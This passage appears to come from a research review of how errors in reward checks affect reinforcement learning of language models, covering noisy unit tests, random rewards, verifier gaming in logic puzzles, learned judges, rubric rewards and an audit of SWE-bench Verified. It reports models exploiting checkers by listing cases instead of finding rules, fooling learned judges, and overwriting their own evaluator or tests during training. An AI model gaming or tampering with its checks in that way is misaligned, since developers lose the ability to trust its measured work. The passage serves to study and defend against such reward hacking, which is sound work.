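With 20% errors, scores late in training were 0.6 points (out of 100) lower than with clean tests, although the 95% interval allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. This fits the earlier formula for random errors, in which the signal shrinks but keeps its direction as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1.

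At a 50% error rate, the test results give no information about which programs are right, yet the highest score was still above the untrained model's 0.487. The effect was larger in a separate exploratory experiment, where the researchers drew false positives and false negatives independently. The model peaked at 0.892 with 5% of each and at 0.781 with 50% of each, so nearly three quarters of the improvement at 5% also appeared when the results were uninformative. But this experiment used a single random seed, and in the repeated runs the share was only about 28%.

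The test results can't explain any of the improvement in the runs with 50% errors, but the penalty for missing code can. The researchers left that penalty uncorrupted, and the untrained model often reached the length limit before finishing its answer. A model that learns to finish scores higher even if it programs no better. Taking the highest score from each run also favours scores that were high by chance. At the fixed points late in training, the runs with 50% errors averaged less than the untrained model and differed enormously from one another.

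The distribution of errors matters as well as their rate. At a 10% error rate, the peak was 0.891 when whole groups were reversed, 0.864 when all the results of individual programs were reversed, and 0.854 when single test results were reversed. Reversing whole groups leaves nine groups in ten untouched, whereas individual errors put some wrong programs ahead of right ones in most groups. Each of the two lower figures comes from two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

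### Gains from random rewards

Gupta and Joshi report that in the 2025 study *Spurious Rewards*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition.

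One explanation involves clipping, a common safeguard that ignores further changes once a token's probability has moved too far from its earlier value. Plesner and colleagues, for example, set the upper limit at 1.28 times the earlier probability. Training then stops pushing up a token that started at 1% once it passes 1.28%, but a token that started at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Clipping can therefore make training on random rewards favour what the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math already tends to reason in code, which presumably helps it with these problems.

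Another explanation is that the model had already been trained on the problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. A third group of researchers argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that strong models from other families also improve under random rewards. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

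Improvement after training doesn't prove that the check was informative. A training run with random rewards would show how much of the gain occurs without information from the check. The problem affects much of the literature, because 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used a Qwen model.

### Tests that reward the same wrong programs every time

Real test suites repeat the same errors rather than making new random ones each time. If a suite includes no negative numbers, a program that fails only on negative numbers passes every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how such repeated errors affect training. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, meaning the question and the standard for the answer were fixed before seeing the data.

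Zhang trained two versions of a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 250 exercises, using five random seeds for each version. One version's reward came from the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other's came from a newer suite of about 105 per exercise. The newer suite replaced the original tests, and for most exercises the two had no tests in common. After 400 training steps, Zhang scored both versions with the newer kind of tests on 292 exercises that neither had trained on.

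The version trained on the weak tests received 8.37 points more reward during training but finished only 0.20 points behind on the new exercises. The 90% interval runs from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss below 1.5 points, and two replications with other model families also stayed within that limit.

This null result is limited. Both versions improved on the untrained model by only about 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the benefit. The models were also small, and the training was short.

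The weak tests did reward many wrong programs. Before training, Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each exercise and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. This audit took little compute and predicted fairly well where the original tests would reward wrong programs. On the exercises it flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the newer tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

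Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs in his records that failed the newer tests and found that 48% were actually wrong. In the remaining cases, the newer tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, required an unstated convention or hit a time limit, or Zhang could not determine the cause. In the two replications, the share was 45% and 63%.

The share of rewarded programs that failed the newer tests barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last, and Zhang found no growth when he doubled the number of steps. Under the condition from Moya and colleagues described earlier, correctness falls only if that share grows fast enough to outweigh the rise in acceptance, which didn't happen here.

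The wrong programs were mostly ones the model would have written without the training. On 9 of the 11 exercises where a characteristic error persisted, the same wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' programs that passed the weak tests. On the exercise with the most persistent error, all 55 wrong programs were different, which suggests that the model hadn't learned one particular trick. When right and wrong programs both passed, they got the same reward, so the reward didn't steer the model towards the wrong ones.

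Harm may still have been concentrated on the kinds of exercise that had weak tests. On new exercises with weak tests, the version trained on the original suite finished 1.60 points behind, compared with 0.03 on the others. However, Zhang made this comparison after seeing the data, five exercises accounted for 60% of the difference, and the replications did not clearly confirm it.

### Listing cases instead of finding the rule

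A policy can exploit a fixed error in the checker much more when a single behavior earns the reward on every task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found such a behavior in puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, their cars and whether each train goes east or west, and the model has to find a short logical rule that explains the directions.

Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A program that checks only the directions accepts "train0 goes east and train1 goes west", because it gives the right direction for every train, even though it isn't a rule like "trains with a red car go east".

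To tell the two apart, Helff and colleagues checked each answer again on the same puzzle with new names. Train0 became t1 and train1 became t2, while the colours and other features stayed the same. The rule about red cars still works, but a list that names train0 no longer matches any train. An answer that passed the original check and failed the renamed one counted as a shortcut. Renaming can't catch an answer that describes each eastbound train by a unique combination of features without finding the pattern.

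The researchers gave each model 1,000 puzzles in four levels of difficulty.

| Model | Shortcuts | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| Eight models without this kind of training | 0 | 0–14% |

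On the hardest level, GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 74% of puzzles, so it would have scored about 77% on the ordinary check instead of 3%. Some of GPT-5's answers disguised the list as a rule by naming every eastbound train's car in a long series of alternatives.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's outputs, because models trained without it took none. The comparison doesn't prove this, since they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo models that had this training, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, also took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training than OLMo-3, took 13.

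A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles, one with the ordinary check and one with the renamed check. With the ordinary check, the training reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renamed check as the reward, no gap appeared. Neither run used a learned judge, so a fixed program can produce reward hacking on its own.

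### Do the results agree?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. They describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues that shows this within one setting. The researchers altered a rule-based checker so that certain words earned the reward even if the answer was wrong. When the word was "python", the share of correct answers after training was 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound checker. When the answer had to open with "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because doing so earned too little reward compared with trying to solve the problem.

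This helps reconcile Zhang's null result with the train puzzles. The weak Python tests required a different wrong program for each exercise, whereas listing the trains worked on every puzzle. But Zhang's models were the smallest, and no experiment has varied model size separately from whether one shortcut works on every task. A larger model might learn a general way to pass weak tests, such as returning the expected outputs from a lookup table.

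If the policy can change the program that scores it, it may get a high score even when the tests have no gaps. Gupta and Joshi cite one experiment in which Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, learned to overwrite its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the programming problems. In another, two of eight models learned to overwrite the tests during reinforcement learning alone. The scoring program therefore needs protection from the policy as well as thorough tests.

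The results for random errors agree less well. With the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the theory predicts slower learning at that rate. Another study found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi point out that this study used a fixed training budget, a KL penalty and no clipping. In theory, a model trained with a KL penalty settles at a level that depends on the error rates, so longer training alone might not have closed the gap.

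Wrong answer keys affect training differently from randomly reversed rewards because they reward the same wrong answer every time. When researchers replaced correct keys with a model's own wrong answers, average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of keys wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Results from randomly reversed rewards therefore don't show how many wrong keys a training set can tolerate.

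Gupta and Joshi also list a disagreement over whether developers should worry more about false positives than false negatives, and cite Plesner and colleagues for giving priority to false positives. The current version of that paper doesn't support this priority. In its experiment, swapping the two error rates left the distribution of learning signals almost unchanged, so it couldn't show which error was worse. Another study that Gupta and Joshi cite did find false positives somewhat more harmful. Final scores were 14.6 when false positives dominated, 16.0 when false negatives did, and 20.8 with a clean check.

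### Searching for bugs before training

Developers can try to find dangerous fixed errors in a check before a policy does. Software engineers often test programs by fuzzing, which means feeding them large numbers of odd or malformed inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing to checks for arithmetic answers, code and tool calls, which are structured commands a model uses to operate other software. He wrote a faulty and a stricter version of each check and looked for wrong answers that only the faulty one accepted.

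The faulty checks accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict checks accepted none. These rates are a poor guide to how often real checks fail, because Ray planted the bugs and designed the inputs to expose them. The experiment is more useful for showing which repairs matter. Requiring a marked final answer cut false positives in arithmetic from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest. For code, the rate fell from 55% to 26% once the check stopped accepting printed text in place of a returned value, and to zero with hidden tests.

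Ray also tried his inputs on existing software. Math-Verify, the Hugging Face answer matcher, accepted 10 of 60 answers that were wrong by his strict standard. All ten mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer, so whether this is a bug depends on what the task requires. A stricter matcher accepted none of the 60, but the share of answers it could read fell from 90% to 76%. A third program accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. A low false positive rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the share of answers the check can read.

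Ray's optimisation experiments used a simple search over prepared answers, not a language model. With the faulty arithmetic check, the search reached an average reward of 0.97, although only 15% of its answers were correct. A policy would have to produce the high-scoring wrong answers itself. Zhang's audit avoids this problem because it uses the model's own answers, but it can miss errors that the model makes only after more training. The two methods therefore complement each other.

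### Rules and learned judges in mathematics

Developers can also replace or supplement a faulty rule with a learned judge, which fixes some errors and introduces others. Huang and colleagues measured both effects in mathematics. When three popular rule-based checkers graded a strong model's answers, over 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of its right answers on average, and up to 22% on the hardest of four problem sets. The checkers rejected a larger share of right answers from more capable models, because those models solved problems with more complicated answers that could be written in more ways.

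False rejections remove training signal, but they don't directly reward a wrong answer. A policy can also learn to avoid false rejections. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that put their answers in a box to satisfy Math-Verify, and one that answered in Chinese because its checker rejected English.

Huang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with each kind of check. The hybrid checks used a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to recheck answers the rules had rejected. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks at the best point of each run.

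| Check used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.0% |
| Rules alone | 55.0% |
| Rules and an ordinary judge | 57.3% |
| Rules and the same judge after tuning | 55.6% |

The ordinary judge added 2.3 points over rules alone but made training take 25.7% longer. In general science, where the rules marked only 47% of correct answers as correct, a hybrid added 3.6 points. The policy learned to fool the tuned judge, not the ordinary one, even though the tuned judge was more accurate on fixed answers. The table reports the best point of that run, which came before the collapse, so it understates the damage.

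The rules in a hybrid do nothing to stop a policy from exploiting a weakness in the judge. They guarantee that easily recognised right answers pass, but every answer they reject still goes to the judge, even if it is a single bracket or a page of gibberish.

The ordinary judge could also be fooled. When Huang and colleagues tested it with deliberately meaningless answers, it accepted 23.6% of those made of empty symbols. The policy never exploited this in training, and they suspect it wasn't strong enough to discover the weakness. Testing a judge with answers designed to fool it can therefore reveal weaknesses that a successful training run doesn't.

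xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, did better. It accepted at most about 1% of the answers in each of the six main types of attack. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout training.

Replacing unit tests with a judge can also make training worse. Plesner and colleagues rewarded a policy using a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass the tests, without running them. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score on the real tests peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached when trained with the tests themselves. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 early in training and ended at 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Each result comes from one run, but there was little reason to risk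 using a judge when a program could run the tests.

Huang and colleagues advise using rules alone where there are rules that recognise nearly all right answers and accept few wrong ones. Otherwise, they recommend a hybrid of rules and a judge, preferably one that gives its verdict directly. Results in both mathematics and science support hybrids, but the preference for direct verdicts is based on attack tests and a single training run. The gain from a better judge may also be small. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

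## Training runs that replace one kind of check with another

The most direct way to compare two checks is to train the same model on the same tasks with each one, changing nothing else. Few studies do this perfectly, because a new kind of reward often needs different data, but several come close enough to show the benefits of a stricter or softer check.

### Rules where they work: DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek used rules to reward its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, code and logic tasks, according to its 2025 report on the model. A program compared final answers with a key or ran code against tests, and another rule rewarded the required format. DeepSeek used no neural reward model for these tasks, either for final answers or for intermediate steps. It wrote that the model being trained may learn to exploit a neural reward model during large-scale training, and that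 retraining the reward model takes extra compute and complicates the process.

DeepSeek had no rules for checking answers to general requests, such as writing and open questions, so it still used learned reward models to score those answers for helpfulness and safety. It limited these rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

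This was an engineering decision, not a controlled comparison. It also depended on having tasks with short, tidy answers that a rule can recognise.

### Matching against a trained judge

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* tested rules on less structured answers. In separate runs, researchers at Tencent and Soochow University trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 school mathematics questions and on 30,000 college exam questions in subjects from law to medicine. The matching rule gave a reward of 1 if the reference answer appeared in the policy's answer and 0 otherwise. They compared this rule with a learned judge of the same size as the policy, tuned on 160,000 verdicts from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. The table gives the share of correct answers after training with one of the three algorithms tested.

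| Reward | Mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.4% | 15.0% |
| Reference appears in the answer | 58.5% | 26.3% |
| Word overlap with the reference | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| 72B judge, yes or no | 61.6% | 28.4% |
| Tuned 7B judge, yes or no | 63.0% | 28.1% |
| Tuned 7B judge, graded | 62.9% | 30.0% |

The paper's text also gives the matching rule's mathematics score as 58.8%. With either score, the rule produced most of the improvement over the original model, and the tuned judge added four or five points.

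Rule-based matching did worse because the reference answers were long. In the mathematics test set they averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with 1.3 words in MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Many included working or answered several sub-questions. A correct answer rarely repeats a long reference word for word, so the rule often scores both right and wrong answers zero. The researchers estimate that only 60.3% of the mathematics questions, and 45.4% of questions across many subjects, have a single numerical answer that a rule can check.

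Word overlap did even worse. It divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Suppose the reference is "12 apples". The correct answer "She buys 3 bags of 4, so she has 12 apples" scores 2/10, while the wrong answer "10 apples" scores 1/3. A policy trained on this score learns to leave out its reasoning, even when the reasoning leads it to the right answer.

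The graded reward was the probability that the judge assigned to a "yes" verdict. It made no difference in mathematics, probably because the judge was nearly always certain. In the college subjects, where an answer may match the reference only loosely, it raised accuracy from 27.3% to 31.2% with one algorithm and from 28.1% to 30.0% with another. With the third, accuracy stayed at about 29%, and with the 72B judge and that same algorithm it fell from 30.3% to 28.8%. Graded scores therefore seem useful for ambiguous matches, but not reliably.

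The quality of the judge also mattered. With a 7B judge that lacked the tuning, the trained policy scored 58.8% in mathematics, compared with 62.7% with the 72B judge.

The gap between the policy trained with the rule and the one trained with the tuned judge grew with longer training. In mathematics, the rule-trained policy had nearly caught up after 60,000 questions, scoring 63.1% against 63.6%, but by 100,000 questions it had fallen to 51.7% while the judge-trained policy had reached 65.0%. In the college subjects, the rule-trained policy's score fell steadily from 26.2% at 20,000 questions to 16.9% at 100,000, close to the original model's score, while the judge-trained policy's score rose from 30.8% to 35.0%.

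Here the policy deteriorated under the fixed rule and kept improving under the learned judge, the reverse of what DeepSeek feared. A rule protects against reward hacking only if it fits the answers it has to check. One possible explanation for the deterioration is that a rule that looks for the reference anywhere in an answer also rewards an answer that lists several candidates.

### Rubrics against overall ratings

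Gunjal and colleagues kept the judge the same and changed the information it was given. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, with GPT-4o-mini rating each answer from 1 to 10, and tested it on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

| What the judge saw besides the prompt and the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (direct rating) | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
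| A model-written rubric, written without a reference | 32.0% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, based on a reference | 35.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on expert answers, with no reward at all, reached only 20.4%.

Showing the judge a reference raised the HealthBench score by 7.8 points. A rubric written without a reference raised it by 8.1, and a rubric based on a reference raised it by 12. The rubrics didn't have to come from a powerful model. In another set of runs, policies trained on rubrics that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote without references scored 31.9%, about the same as those trained with the reference-guided rating. This suggests that much of the benefit came from giving the judge an explicit list of criteria. But HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so a policy that has learned to satisfy such lists has an advantage there regardless of the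 quality of its advice.

The smaller differences are weak evidence, because two runs with what appears to be the same kind of rubric scored 35.9% and 37.2%. The 1.1-point lead of model-written rubrics over human ones could therefore be chance. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about pitfalls did not change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the model-written pitfalls were too vague to penalise real mistakes. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and free of errors, did worse than a separate rubric for each prompt.

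In the main experiments, with about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, rubrics beat direct ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 7% gain would turn a score of 35% into about 37.5%. Rubrics also slightly beat the reference-guided rating.

### Making open-ended tasks checkable

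Some researchers keep the exact check and change the task, so that a program can mark something about an open-ended answer.

#### Choosing the better answer

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* gives the policy pairs of answers from existing preference data. The policy reasons about which answer is better and ends with A or B, and a program compares that letter with the recorded preference. This check is exact, but the recorded preference is still somebody's earlier judgement, with whatever biases it had.

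The multiple-choice questions also test judging but not writing. When the researchers trained on these questions alone, the policy's responses stayed very short. They therefore added a small amount of ordinary reward-model training, using 5% of a set of general prompts, with a weight of 0.1. This brought back a learned proxy to supervise writing.

A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 32.7 over seven benchmarks before training, 37.5 after training with the reward model alone and 40.8 with the combined method. The two training runs used mostly different prompts, and when the prompts were the same, the combined method's lead was 1.75 points instead of 3.29. Training directly on the same preference pairs with DPO reached only 33.8, so the gain didn't come simply from more preference data. For a model without built-in reasoning, the combined method beat the reward model alone by only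 0.5 points.

#### Matching key content and style

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns a reference answer into many small checks. Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that an answer should cover and picks short keywords for each from the reference. It also writes three to six short programs that test features such as length, number of paragraphs and use of lists. During training, fixed programs do all the scoring, and the reward is the average of the content and style scores.

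The content score looks at the order of the keywords as well as their presence. For each key point, it is

length of the longest shared sequence / length of the longer keyword sequence.

Suppose the question is how to restart a router, and the reference contains the keywords "unplug", "30 seconds" and "reset button", in that order. An answer with only the first and last scores 2/3. An answer that goes through the full sequence twice scores 3/6, because only three of its six keywords match the reference in order.

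The denominator was essential. When Jiang and colleagues instead rewarded the share of keywords that appeared anywhere, the policy wrote extremely long answers to include as many as possible. It averaged 17.8 on five open-ended benchmarks, compared with 31.1 for the full method and 18.1 with no content reward. The crude counting method caused reward hacking even though the reward used no learned judge.

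The programs can't check meaning, so "Do not unplug the router for 30 seconds or press the reset button" gets full marks for content because it contains all three keywords in the right order. A good answer that takes a different approach from the reference gets little credit. Jiang and colleagues use three references per prompt to allow for variety, though a single reference worked nearly as well (30.7).

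| Training of a 3-billion-parameter model | Open-ended average |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| Imitating 10,000 references | 26.7 |
| Imitating 100,000 references | 30.5 |
| BLEU score against the reference | 23.8 |
| Rubrics marked by GPT-4o-mini | 28.3 |
| Reward model | 28.8 |
| Keywords and style | 31.1 |

All the reward-based runs used 10,000 prompts. Preparing the checks cost about $21. Compared with random rewards, the checks added 0.7% to the time per training step, while the reward model added 8.3%.

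#### A game with a known answer

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on a game based on "Who Is the Spy?". Five copies of the model summarise the same document, but one copy, the spy, sees it with 20% of the text masked. All five then read one another's summaries and vote on which came from the spy. The program that runs the game chose the spy, so it can check with certainty whether each vote is right.

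The exact reward goes only to the voters. A writer's reward depends on how many votes it attracts:

spy's reward = −β(s − c)

other writer's reward = (β/4)(s − c) − λ(v − c),

where s is the number of votes for the spy, c the average number of votes for each of the other four, and v the number for that particular writer. The constants β and λ set the strength of the two effects. If the spy gets three votes and one other writer gets two, then c is 0.5. With both constants at 1, the spy's reward is −2.5, the suspected writer's is −0.875, and each of the remaining three gets 1.125. The rewards add up to zero.

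The votes come from a language model that compares summaries and looks for the weakest, so it is an LLM judge. The paper calls the whole reward self-verifiable, but a comment in its description of the algorithm labels the writers' rewards "non-verifiable". The exact check trains the judge, whose votes then train the writers. This could still work better than a fixed judge, because the judge keeps learning as the writers change.

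The game rewards answers that don't look as if the writer lacked information. This is closely related to quality in a summary, where omissions matter most, but less obviously in a story, since a dull story based on the full prompt may arouse less suspicion than an original one that departs from it. In 100 games for each task, GPT-4o tended to rank answers lower when their writers received more votes. The skills didn't always carry over to other tasks. GPT-4o preferred creative writing by a model trained on the summary game to the untrained model's 59.1% of the time, but it preferred creative writing by a model trained on a mathematics version only 40.9% of the time.

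### Exact and judged rewards in one run

Developers usually want a model that can solve equations and write letters. Jiang and colleagues tested whether one training run can use an exact reward for mathematics and a softer one for everything else. Each run below used 10,000 prompts in total.

| Prompts and rewards | Mathematics | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| Mathematics only, exact reward | 51.9 | 22.6 |
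| Open-ended only, keywords and style | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| Half and half, exact reward plus keywords and style | 51.9 | 30.7 |
| Half and half, exact reward plus reward model | 50.4 | 28.2 |

Mixing the exact reward with keywords and style barely lowered scores on either kind of task. Replacing keywords and style with a reward model lowered both scores, even though the mathematics prompts still used the exact reward.

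*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* trained a 30-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, combining program checks and an LLM judge's marks in the reward for a single answer. Programs handled about 61% of the criteria in the data used to train the study's grader, and the judge marked the rest. An answer that fails an essential criterion gets no credit for the others.

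The researchers compared this mixed reward with an exact check of the final answer alone on three training sets. The original model averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks. Training with the exact check raised the average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, and training with the mixed reward raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. Most of the improvement came from the exact check, and the mixed reward added 0.8 to 1.7 points. Some of that extra gain may not come from the judge, because the mixed reward also checked intermediate facts by program and rescaled the scores within each group.

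For criteria that a program can check, the grader first has a language model extract the relevant value from the answer without seeing the correct one, and the program then compares the two. In an audit of the grader, letting the language model decide these criteria itself barely changed accuracy on ordinary answers (95.3%, compared with 95.0%). But the share of bad answers that got credit rose from 18.0% to 21.2% among answers designed to fool the grader, and from 11.5% to 15.1% among answers that never stated a final choice. Showing the extractor the correct value raised the share of adversarial answers accepted to 22.4%, apparently because the extractor sometimes copied that value instead of finding it in the answer.

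### Who scores the comparison

All these comparisons depend on a final score, and a biased scorer can produce a false gain. Suppose two policies write equally good answers, but one learned from its training judge to use more headings. If the judge in the final test picks the answer with more headings in 20% of comparisons and decides the rest fairly, that policy wins all of the 20% and half of the remaining 80%, for a total of 60%. A fair judge would have found a tie, with each policy winning about half the time.

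The risk is greatest when the same model, or the same type of rubric, is used for both training and testing. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy won most comparisons made with the rubrics but lost most of those made without them. The studies in this section vary considerably in how well they guard against this risk.

| Study | Source of the main score | Human graders | Test with fixed answers or rules |
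|---|---|---|---|
| *Crossing the Reward Bridge* | Qwen2.5-72B, which taught the training judge | No | No |
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, also the training judge, with HealthBench rubrics | No | GPQA-Diamond |
| *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* | Mostly LLM judges | No | IFEval |
| Jiang and colleagues | Mostly GPT-4.1-mini | No | IFEval; knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code |
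| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Yes, for creative writing | Mathematics and general reasoning |
| *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* | Rules for fixed-form answers, GPT-4o-mini for the rest | No | The fixed-form questions |

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, the tuned judge learned from Qwen2.5-72B, which later graded the test. If Qwen2.5-72B tends to accept a certain kind of wrong answer, the tuned judge probably does too, so the policy gets credit for that answer both in training and on the test. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa above 0.86), which makes a large error on ordinary answers unlikely but doesn't rule out a shared weakness that the policy learned to exploit. The policy trained by matching had no such advantage, so the true gap between the two policies may be smaller than reported.

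Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and testing. Mahmoud and colleagues later used the same model as their weak grader, and a medical policy learned to exploit its errors. GPQA-Diamond is a better test because it has an answer key, and GPT-4o was used only when a program couldn't extract the chosen option. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was much smaller than on HealthBench.

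The other studies show a similar pattern. In the multiple-choice study, the 14-billion-parameter model beat reward-model training by 10.6 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 6.1 on a creative-writing benchmark, but by 1.3 on IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer follows explicit instructions. Jiang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter policy led the reward model by 2.3 points on the open-ended benchmarks and by 1 point on the average of four tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. It led by 4.9 points on IFEval, but many IFEval instructions concern format and wording, which the style programs also reward.

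Bias in the judges could explain the smaller gains on independent tests. They could also occur without bias, because training a policy to write better letters wouldn't necessarily make it better at chemistry. A test with an answer key can confirm that a method improved something real, but it can't measure how much of the improvement in writing was real.

Choosing a model by its test results also biases its reported scores upward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* reports, for each training run, the saved version with the best average on the same 15 benchmarks. This applies to both methods, so it doesn't obviously favour either, but a lead of about a point is small enough for the choice of version to matter.

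Human graders confirmed that the improvement in writing was not an artifact of GPT-4o's judgments. In a test by Wang and colleagues, ten PhD students ranked anonymous answers to 400 creative-writing prompts, 40 prompts each. The students preferred the 4-billion-parameter policy trained on the game to the original model on 80% of prompts from one benchmark and 85% from another, while GPT-4o had preferred it on 81% and 75%. They also preferred it to two other self-training methods at least 72% of the time.

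The students didn't compare the game with rubric rewards. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o for that comparison, and it preferred the game-trained policy 59% and 56% of the time over a policy trained on rubrics that Qwen3.5-27B marked. When GPT-4o itself marked the rubrics, the game-trained policy won 49% and 48% of the time. The rubric-trained policy had then been trained to score well with GPT-4o, so people might have preferred the game-trained policy more often than GPT-4o did.

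## Audits of benchmarks and reports from models in use

Controlled experiments can isolate the cause of a failure, but most use small models, short training runs and checks that the researchers picked or broke on purpose. Audits of public benchmarks and companies' accounts of their own products concern the largest models and the checks that developers rely on. They can prove that a failure happens at that scale, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens, because people usually investigate only after something looks wrong. They also rarely isolate a cause, since companies seldom retrain a commercial model with a single change.

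### Coding tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from the public records of 12 Python projects. Each task combines an issue (a report of a bug or a missing feature) with the pull request that resolved it (the code changes and tests a programmer submitted). The model sees the issue and the old code but not the tests. It passes if its changes make the new tests succeed without breaking the tests of unrelated features.

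Some of these tests rejected good fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three software engineers and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The new set became a standard measure of coding ability. By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible.

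OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark. The company took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. Another team rechecked every fault the engineers reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, solutions could pass the tests only if they were written in one specific way. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests imported a function called "get_annotation". That name wasn't in the task description, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. One such task was based on a pull request that fixed three problems in a mathematical function. The tests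 covered all three, but the description included only one. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

OpenAI audited only 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% figure represents about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only three points above the best model. The audit would also have missed most tasks whose tests accept wrong programs, because those tasks are easy to pass and a strong model would rarely fail them.

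A model can pass an unfair test if the answer was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only" that wasn't specified in the description, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the software had gained such a setting around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected line of code and its line number. These results show that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but they don't show how many points this added to the models' scores.

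The fixed tests were at fault in this case, and no learned judge scored the outputs. Remembering a solution is also different from searching for loopholes. But faulty tests and remembered solutions make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original code is more likely to pass a test with hidden requirements than a model that solves the problem.

### A replacement with similar faults

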